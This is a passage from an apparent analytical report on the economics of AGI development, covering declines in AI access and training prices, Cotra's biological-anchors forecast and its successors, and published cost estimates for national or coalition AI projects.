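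The price of a lower level of performance has fallen similarly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the price of GPT-3.5's performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a decline of about 19-fold a year.

Price per token is an incomplete guide to the bill, because models differ in how many tokens they use:

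**cost of a task = price per token × tokens used**

If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens while reasoning, the cost of the task only halves. Harder tasks tend to need more tokens. In a February 2026 reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively.

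*The Price of Progress* deals with this by multiplying prices by the number of tokens each model used. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They gave two further reasons why their rate was lower than Epoch AI's. Their data began in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and they had nearly ten times as many models per test.

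The rate also depends on the level of performance. In the same study, the cost of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate, again counting the tokens used, that the cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest for newly reached levels of capability. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, it fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a level had just been reached and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. One explanation, which Epoch AI did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

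All of these studies follow the cheapest adequate model, which assumes a buyer who switches whenever a better offer appears. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated prices across the whole market for text and code models. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 test scores, matched it to posted prices, and fitted this equation:

**log of price = constant + (price of extra capability × capability) + month effect**

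The month effect shows how the price of a model of constant capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Average posted prices rose slightly over the same period. The decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. It happened in a few steps in 2025, and the price at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

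Zhu's figure is a price per token. For the price per completed task, Zhu found no reliable trend and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The sample included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, so it cannot confirm or refute that estimate.

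Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by market tier and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, six tests | Lowest price per token at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 13-fold |
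| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du | Price per token within a market tier | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

A finance ministry that expects to keep switching to the cheapest adequate model for each job can use the 5-fold to 13-fold rates of price decline. A ministry that signs a long contract with a single supplier should expect prices to fall much more slowly, since Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year.

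### Buying access and being able to train

A state that needs a model's answers can buy them, though this would not enable it to train the model itself. According to Pplware, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 each. Ten million such questions would have cost about $3 million at the first price and $4,000 at the second.

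A state that trains its own model also misses out on some of the fall in access prices. Gundlach and colleagues compared all the best-value models with the open-weight ones, whose sellers can add little profit because anyone may download and run them. On a mathematics test, the cost of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all the best-value models and 4.7-fold across the open-weight ones. The researchers attributed the gap to competition reducing profit margins, which a state does not pay on a model it trains itself.

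Confusing the two rates produces large errors. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. If the cost falls 2.7-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, the same capability will cost about $51 million to train in three years. A planner who mistakenly used the 13-fold access rate would budget less than $500,000.

Access has its own risks. Its price can stay high even when the cost of providing it falls, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out for countries outside the small group of leading AI producers. The supplier can also raise the price or stop selling. A state that wants a guaranteed supply has to hold a copy of a model or be able to train one, and it should budget for that separately.

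### Declines too narrow for an AGI budget

The GPT-2 series tracks a model that can now be trained on eight chips. Leaked information cited by Scharre suggests that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000, and an AGI project might need far more. Keeping that many chips working together is an engineering problem that does not arise in a two-hour run on one machine. The fall in GPT-2's cost also includes a catch-up gain, which the first project to reach AGI would not get.

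The size of the decline in the price of use is less certain than its direction, because the estimates depend on tests, and test scores can rise without a matching rise in useful ability. Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years, which might mean that some models had seen the questions during training. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40–59% to about 30%.

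The evidence is weakest for work that resembles a job. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given score fell 4.7-fold a year. They had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a 1.5-fold rise to a 32-fold fall. AGI would have to do long and varied work of this kind, and none of the series tracks the price of such work.

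Even an accurate estimate of how fast training gets cheaper would apply to only part of a national project's budget. Suppose a project costs $40 billion, with $10 billion for the final training run and the rest for experiments, staff, data and buildings. If a year's delay cut the cost of the run 2.5-fold and left everything else unchanged, the run would cost $4 billion and the project $34 billion. The delay would save 60% on the run but only 15% on the whole budget.

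## Compute requirements and willingness to spend in the biological-anchors models

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the compute requirement in the cost identity. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike AGI, TAI is defined by its effects on the world, but many later writers treat the two as the same goal.

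The draft has four parts. They are a range of estimates for the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, a curve by which that requirement falls, a curve for the price of computing, and a curve for willingness to spend, the largest sum anyone would pay for one training run in a given year. The model becomes affordable in the first year when:

**willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020**

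This is the cost identity rearranged to give a date instead of a price.

### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra used the human brain as her reference point because it shows that general intelligence is possible. The amount of computation it took to "train" a brain is unclear, so she considered six estimates, which she called anchors. The table gives the median compute requirement for each anchor, the probability she assigned to that anchor, and her assumptions about algorithmic progress.

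| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
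| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
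| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the draft swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>**

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Her central estimate for the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and she raised it tenfold for a model built with 2020 methods. P is the number of parameters, about 3×10<sup>14</sup>. KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, about 10<sup>13</sup>. K and α come from experiments on how data requirements grow with model size.

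The effective horizon, H, is the length of one example in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience the developer needs to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A developer can judge a next-word prediction almost at once, but may need months to judge whether a research project was worth doing.

Multiplying the central values gives 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra's full calculation, which combined the uncertainty in every factor, gave about ten times more, or 10<sup>30</sup>. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the requirement is the 3×10<sup>34</sup> FLOP in the table. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

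### What someone could afford

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the 2025 price and with 2020 algorithms, the median lifetime run would cost $25 billion, the short-horizon run $25 trillion, and the medium-horizon run $75 quadrillion, which is several hundred times the world's annual output. At these costs, the larger anchors would be unaffordable without decades of progress.

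Cotra's spending curve begins at $1 billion in 2025. The most expensive published run she knew of in 2020 had cost about $1 million, and she guessed that unpublished runs might have reached $2 million to $8 million, so she expected a very fast rise over five years. After 2025 the curve doubles every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She thought large technology companies could raise that much from their cash and by borrowing.

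She based the upper limit on two government megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a state could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% a year for five years because transformative AI would be worth more, for a total of 5% of one year's GDP. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, so the limit for the final run is 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, growing 3% a year.

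### One crossing, worked through

The table below uses the medium-horizon anchor and a 2020 US GDP of $21 trillion. For simplicity, each curve changes at a constant rate until it reaches its limit, and algorithmic progress begins in 2025.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Most anyone would pay | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 4×10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4×10<sup>26</sup> |
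| 2030 | 5×10<sup>33</sup> | 1.6×10<sup>18</sup> | $5.7 billion | 9×10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2035 | 9×10<sup>32</sup> | 6.4×10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2×10<sup>29</sup> |
| 2040 | 1.7×10<sup>32</sup> | 2.6×10<sup>19</sup> | $181 billion | 4.6×10<sup>30</sup> |
| 2045 | 3×10<sup>31</sup> | 1.0×10<sup>20</sup> | $439 billion | 4.5×10<sup>31</sup> |

Affordable compute catches up with required compute during 2044. Until 2042 the gap between them shrinks 2.6-fold a year, with spending and algorithms each contributing a factor of 1.41 and chips a factor of 1.32. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2042, and after that the gap shrinks only 1.9-fold a year. In Cotra's own version the curves flatten gradually as they near their limits, so the crossing comes later.

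She repeated this for the whole distribution of requirements. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution below the compute affordable that year. According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### The 2022 revision and the record since 2020

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the probabilities to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected. Possible regulation, the huge investment required and the difficulty of turning capabilities into economic impact were reasons to expect later dates. In the simplified sum, replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the short-horizon one moves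 the crossing from 2044 to late 2036.

The 2020 forecast of affordable compute has held up well. It implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4, released that July. It also assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32% more computing each year, close to the long-run rate measured for chips.

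Other forecasts of spending were much less accurate. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. They also expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, and slower progress in chips. With their numbers, her model gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, less than half her own estimate.

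Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, and lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but could only approach a transformative model through proxies. She also warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her fastest assumption equals an efficiency gain of 1.41-fold a year, lower than even Patel and Han's low figure of 1.57-fold for small language models.

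Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with two forecasts, Cotra's and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing about 1.3-fold. Measured growth was 10.7-fold, with algorithms contributing threefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and measured growth. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

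Cotra capped algorithmic improvement for the medium-horizon anchor at 1,000-fold. At threefold a year from 2020, algorithms would reach that cap in a little over six years, by late 2026. A planner who changed only the halving time would have the compute requirement stop falling almost immediately, so correcting the rate also means reconsidering the cap.

### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

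Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first published in 2023, kept Cotra's structure but derived the compute requirement from a scaling law of the kind described earlier instead of from the brain. The closer a language model's error comes to the unavoidable minimum, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from an expert's. Epoch AI asked how much compute a model would need to pass as a human expert in a text about as long as a scientific paper, reasoning that AI able to write such papers would probably be transformative.

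This calculation gives a rough upper limit, because developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people word by word. Epoch AI therefore shrank the estimates towards 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement of 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP became 10<sup>30</sup>. The adjustment is a judgement, as are several of the inputs, which came from polls of Epoch AI's own staff.

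On the other side of the comparison the model multiplies three things:

**effective FLOP = algorithmic gain × investment × FLOP per dollar**

Investment starts from $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and grows roughly 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, much faster than Cotra's curve after 2025. The limit is a share of world output, with an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. As spending nears the limit, the model bends the curve with this function:

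**actual value = limit × (1 − e<sup>−(unconstrained value ÷ limit)</sup>)**

If spending on trend would be a tenth of the limit, actual spending is 9.5% of the limit, so the limit has little effect. If spending on trend would equal the limit, actual spending is 63% of it.

The model's FLOP per dollar includes all the computation a chip does before it is replaced, which happens after about three years if hardware improves 30% a year. That gives 4×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2023, more than twice Berg and Ho's figure for a single 100-day run.

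The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI presented this as the result of a well-informed extrapolation and said it was not the authors' overall view. Much of the spread in dates comes from giving each input a range of values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for using single values for chip prices and algorithms, which made her forecast too confident.

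### How much weak anchors matter

Her six medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether, partly because he did not trust the anchors and partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, which discusses a 2020 review by David Roodman, reports that he mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

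Astral Codex Ten replies that the extremes cancel out. The most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, sits near the middle, and a model that used it alone would give almost the same dates. The paradigm shift in Yudkowsky's second point had not happened by early 2026. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* concedes most of the criticisms but argues that the method is useful for setting limits on the date.

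These replies support a projected date better than a projected budget. If the gap shrinks 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the crossing date by about 2.4 years, or by one year at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. But if a spender has already chosen the year of its run, the same error changes the bill tenfold, however fast algorithms improve.

Cotra also put her effort in the wrong place. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the 2020 compute requirement and little on prices, algorithms or spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly argued that her elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep improving. He was right that one or two inputs could decide the result, though he misjudged which would matter most.

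### Spending that responds to progress

In both models, spending follows a curve set in advance. Unusually fast algorithmic progress makes AGI cheaper but does not change how much anyone is willing to spend, and a spending boom does not speed up algorithmic progress. Neither assumption is realistic, since investors put in more when AI becomes more useful, and some of that money pays for experiments that improve algorithms.

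In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. They studied the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the two must grow in proportion. Slower growth in compute would therefore also slow the gains from algorithms. This conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute, which the steady growth of both series cannot prove.

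Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, represents the world economy as if one benevolent planner ran it. Every year the planner maximises the present value of consumption by dividing output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing equipment, and research on hardware and software. An increase in effective compute automates more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Willingness to spend is therefore a result of the model and changes with expected returns.

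The planner also faces adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. In an invented example using a cost formula common in economics, a country has $100 billion of computing equipment, and expanding it carries an extra cost of half the square of the year's investment, divided by the existing stock. Adding $100 billion in one year costs $150 billion. Adding $50 billion in each of two years costs about $121 billion, because each step is smaller and the second starts from a larger base. In a model with these costs, a government that waits until algorithms need less compute and then builds everything at once loses some of the savings from waiting.

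GATE has two optional extensions that affect the timing of investment. In one, the planner is unsure how much compute automation needs and learns from results, which GATE's designers expect to dampen investment. In the other, the planner ignores part of the wider benefit of research and so spends too little on it. The designers acknowledge that GATE treats algorithmic progress as a single number that works equally well at every scale, and that it does not model data. GATE also assumes a single world planner with no rivals, so governments cannot use it to decide how to respond to a rival.

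### A spending curve for a state

Cotra predicted willingness to spend, but a government can choose how much to spend. Berg and Ho concluded that a US project spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak could complete a 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP run by the end of 2027. In Cotra's projections, a run of that size does not become affordable until about the start of 2035.

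How much time a larger budget saves depends on when Cotra's projected spending would meet the compute requirement. Under the short-horizon anchor, that happens in late 2036, with a training run costing about $60 billion. A US government willing to spend 1% of GDP on one run could meet the requirement in mid-2033 for about $310 billion, paying five times as much to get there three years earlier. Under the medium-horizon anchor, being willing to spend 1% of GDP would save no time, because Cotra's projected spending already reaches that level by 2044. The government would have to be willing to spend 2% to meet the requirement about a year sooner.

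A country with an economy a seventh the size of America's that also caps spending at 1% of GDP would reach its medium-horizon crossing around 2050, between five and six years after the United States, unless it can use what the leader has learned. The delay is long because algorithmic gains reach their 1,000-fold limit at about the start of 2045. After that, only cheaper chips and economic growth close the gap, by about 1.36-fold a year.

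Extra spending saves less time when efficiency improves faster. At Cotra's rates, doubling the share of GDP spent brings the medium-horizon crossing forward by about a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year with no ceiling, the same doubling would bring it forward by only about six months.

The curve covers only the final training run. In 2020 Cotra estimated that a full project costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. At her assumed ratio of five, the project behind the $430 billion run of 2044 would cost more than $2 trillion. Most of that money would be needed before the final run began.

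## How published national-project estimates treat algorithmic progress

In the biological-anchors models, better algorithms reduce the compute required and bring forward the year in which someone can afford it. Four estimates of the cost of a national AI project, published between 2024 and 2026, range from about €30 billion to trillions of dollars, and faster algorithmic progress alone would not lower any of them. They are based on a budget, a trend or a competitor's purchases, not on the cost of reaching a fixed capability, which better algorithms would reduce.

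### Turning a budget into compute

Berg and Ho began with the money. Their government-led project would pool the private sector's chips and spend at the peak rate of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They put the first at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and the second at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Three years at the higher rate cost $732 billion. Their notes convert that money into compute:

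**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP**

The factor of 0.8 excludes the fifth of the budget that goes to costs other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year for chips. The bracket adds up three years of purchases. Because of the yearly hardware gain of 1.3, these buy as much as 3.99 years of spending at first-year prices, or about $779 billion. The remaining factors convert chip spending into compute for a 100-day run, using the earlier figure of about 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar.

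Without the yearly hardware gain, the same money would buy 8.9×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, so better chips add about a third. The calculation has no term for algorithmic progress, so its result is an amount of physical training compute and does not measure what the trained model could do. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from July 2025, when Berg and Ho published, a run that began in late 2027 would be equivalent to one using more than ten times as much compute with mid-2025 algorithms.

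This omission makes sense because they asked how much computing the United States could assemble and whether it could supply the electricity. But it can mislead a reader who compares their answer with an estimate of the compute required. Their headline figure of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP exceeds only the lifetime anchor, the smallest of Cotra's six, but her anchors assume 2020 algorithms. With threefold annual progress since then, the 2027 run would be equivalent to about 4×10<sup>32</sup> FLOP of 2020-algorithm compute, which also exceeds the short-horizon anchor.

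Berg and Ho checked their result a second way, by projecting Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI computing. On that trend, American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware and end up with the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a run of 3×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. An Apollo-sized budget would therefore roughly match what the private sector was already on course to spend. Much of the project's effect would come from putting the chips under one organisation, and Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would bring compute scaling forward by about a year.

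Their schedule was already tight when they published it. A 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to begin in September, less than 27 months after publication, so three full annual budgets would not fit before it unless the project also took over chips that companies already owned. They acknowledged that developers need time for trial runs before such a large jump in scale, and that the project's own demand could push up chip prices. A 25% price rise would cut the compute by a fifth.

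### Spending the gains on a better model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave algorithms a much larger role in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. His forecast, in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and extended both trends from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

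| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2 very likely, 3 plausible | 100 to 1,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Effective compute | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |

Half an order of magnitude a year from each source adds up to four orders of magnitude over four years, one less than his best guess. Although his forecast relies heavily on algorithms, the fifth has to come from spending. It requires the larger of his two figures for physical compute, which he expected to take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, compared with tens of billions for the smaller figure.

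His efficiency trend comes from the studies of image recognition and language models described earlier. But he estimated that efficiency improved by only one to two orders of magnitude in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while the trend would have given two. He explained that GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2 and that OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in 2022, so the period contained closer to two years of algorithmic progress. He also expected the easy improvements to run out, but thought fast-growing research budgets would make up for it.

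Aschenbrenner left a third kind of gain, which he called "unhobbling", off this scale. These are changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or working with software tools. He judged these gains to be about as large as the other two, and they usually take only a fraction of the main training run's compute.

*Situational Awareness* gives its cost estimates in a separate chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner priced whole clusters instead of single training runs, because a developer cannot rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and it also needs the cluster for experiments and failed runs. He estimated that the GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million, and projected from this that the largest cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion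 in 2030.

These prices depend on only two trends. Physical compute grows about threefold a year, and a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't affect the prices, so a developer whose methods improved a hundredfold would pay the same and get a more capable model. Aschenbrenner did express the gains as a saving in training time, calculating that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equivalent in about a minute, thanks to both bigger clusters and better algorithms.

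The trillion-dollar figure looks high even on his assumptions. A cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, but eight years of 35% annual improvement in computing power per dollar would bring that down to about $450 billion. He warned, however, that building new power supply would make data centres more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, which extrapolates from machines that companies have built, puts the leading system of June 2030 at $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, compared with his 100 gigawatts. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data centre of the size he expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

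Aschenbrenner also thought it pretty likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than expected. Yet *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power. That is at least ten times his estimate for an AGI cluster. The project he described also had to stay ahead of China and rebuild American defences around the new systems, and he expected that having the most compute would still matter after AGI.

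The essays and the Epoch AI estimate also use different historical benchmarks for spending. Aschenbrenner wrote that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho counted NASA's entire budget and found a peak twice as high for Apollo. With Aschenbrenner's 0.4%, their calculation would give about 6×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

### Matching a competitor's purchases

Two cost estimates for countries without a leading AI company are scaled to American companies' plans. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), from a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposed a European laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over three years. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years for a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia that other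 allies could join. It was published in June 2026, after the US government had shut off Fable 5, then the leading model.

| Item | *CERN for AI*, three years | *The Moonshot*, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Energy supply | €1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion | – |
| Compute rented or taken over while data centres are built | – | $25 billion |
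| Buying existing AI companies | – | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | – | $3 billion |
| Payments to keep public support | – | $80 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | about $500 billion |

The European costing starts with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, at €65,000 apiece, or €13 billion in total. Juijn and colleagues added 28% for connections within racks and 15% for connections between racks, then €14 million per megawatt for buildings and cooling at a site load of 470 megawatts. They assumed 3,000 staff at €500,000 each a year. Recalculating from these rates gives about €5.6 billion for connections and €0.9 billion for energy, while Juijn and colleagues list €5 billion and €1.5 billion. The differences cancel out, so the total is still €31.5 billion.

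This arithmetic does not depend on algorithmic efficiency. Juijn and colleagues described algorithmic progress as rapid and perhaps accelerating, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 100 to 200 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and seemed comparable in performance. But they chose the number of chips to make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026, and did not reduce that number to allow for better methods. They also budgeted for a single round of purchases, although their cost chart runs to 2028. A cluster that matched the leaders in 2026 would fall behind in its second year if those companies kept expanding.

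Juijn and colleagues acknowledged that Europe could not match American models with equal hardware alone, because American companies could draw on years of confidential algorithmic progress. They therefore advised against competing directly. Their proposed laboratory would aim for trustworthy AI and divide its computing among three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches. The €30–35 billion covers competitive infrastructure for that research, and they did not claim that it would pay for AGI.

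Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues wrote their sequel, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources. They took its success as evidence that the best-funded player might not win, but kept their earlier estimate of €30–35 billion. They argued that greater efficiency improved Europe's chances without reducing what it should spend.

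Leicht was more sceptical of the same evidence. According to Leicht, the widely quoted training costs of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 cover only a final run and leave out experiments, the computing used by the developer's own coding agents, and the increasingly expensive later stages of training. Leicht guessed that the coalition would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory had scheduled, rather than estimating a requirement. This came to about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The coalition would need less computing than such a company to serve customers, but might need more for research.

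Any expected efficiency gain is implicit in the American company's plan. A laboratory bases its chip orders on its revenue, its rivals and its expectations about algorithms, and an outsider cannot separate their effects. If a new method cut the compute needed for today's models tenfold, the company might use the chips it had already ordered to train a better model. The benchmark would then stay the same, and so would the coalition's budget, which is based on it.

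The benchmark also rises as competitors' plans grow. In less than two years, the estimated compute portion went from €24.5 billion in the European report to at least $275 billion in Leicht's. Part of the increase comes from scope, because Leicht counted a laboratory's whole build-out and the European report counted a smaller set of clusters. Leicht expected American companies to add more than they had already scheduled, so the $275 billion is closer to a minimum. Cheaper hardware did not offset the rise. The European figure is about €61,000 per chip, including the data centre, and Leicht's is $92,000 to $100,000 for the same generation, because Leicht expected an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market to pay a premium.

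Leicht's budget does include algorithms, as something the coalition has to buy. Its technical staff of about 3,000 would cost some $40 billion over four years, or more than $3 million per person per year, over six times the European report's figure. Much of that premium pays for what the staff already know. Leicht described hiring from leading laboratories as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", since researchers bring unpublished techniques with them. The $25 billion for acquiring companies would also buy data and intellectual property, and the $3 billion for foreign AI agents would speed up research until the project had its own. Together with the whole staff bill, these items come to $93 billion, nearly a fifth of the total. The cost identity assumes that a project starts with the best available algorithms, but a latecomer might have to spend this much to get them. Leicht expected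 fewer chances to buy this knowledge as laboratories became more secretive.

Leicht claimed only that the numbers were probably within the right order of magnitude. For example, the budget allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, who would cost $3–5 billion over four years at $5–8 million a year each. This difference hardly affects the total, which depends far more on the choice of benchmark and the decision to aim for the frontier. Leicht argued that a cheaper project a few months behind the frontier would fail in the circumstances that justified building one.

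### What faster progress would do to each bill

| Treatment of algorithmic gains | Estimates | Effect if algorithms improve faster than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Berg and Ho | The same money buys the same FLOP. |
| Used to raise capability | Situational Awareness | The same money produces a more capable model. |
| Implicit in a competitor's plans | Juijn and colleagues; Leicht | The bill changes only if the competitor changes its plans. |
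| Used to lower cost | None of the four | The bill for a chosen capability falls. |

Scharre's forecast for GPT-4-level models and Cotra's calculation of when a training run becomes affordable both track the cost of a fixed capability over time. Of the four national-project estimates, only Aschenbrenner's comes close to specifying such a capability, with his guess that a $100 billion cluster would suffice for AGI. He did not track the price of that capability over time, but at his own rates of progress in algorithms and chips, it would fall more than fourfold a year.

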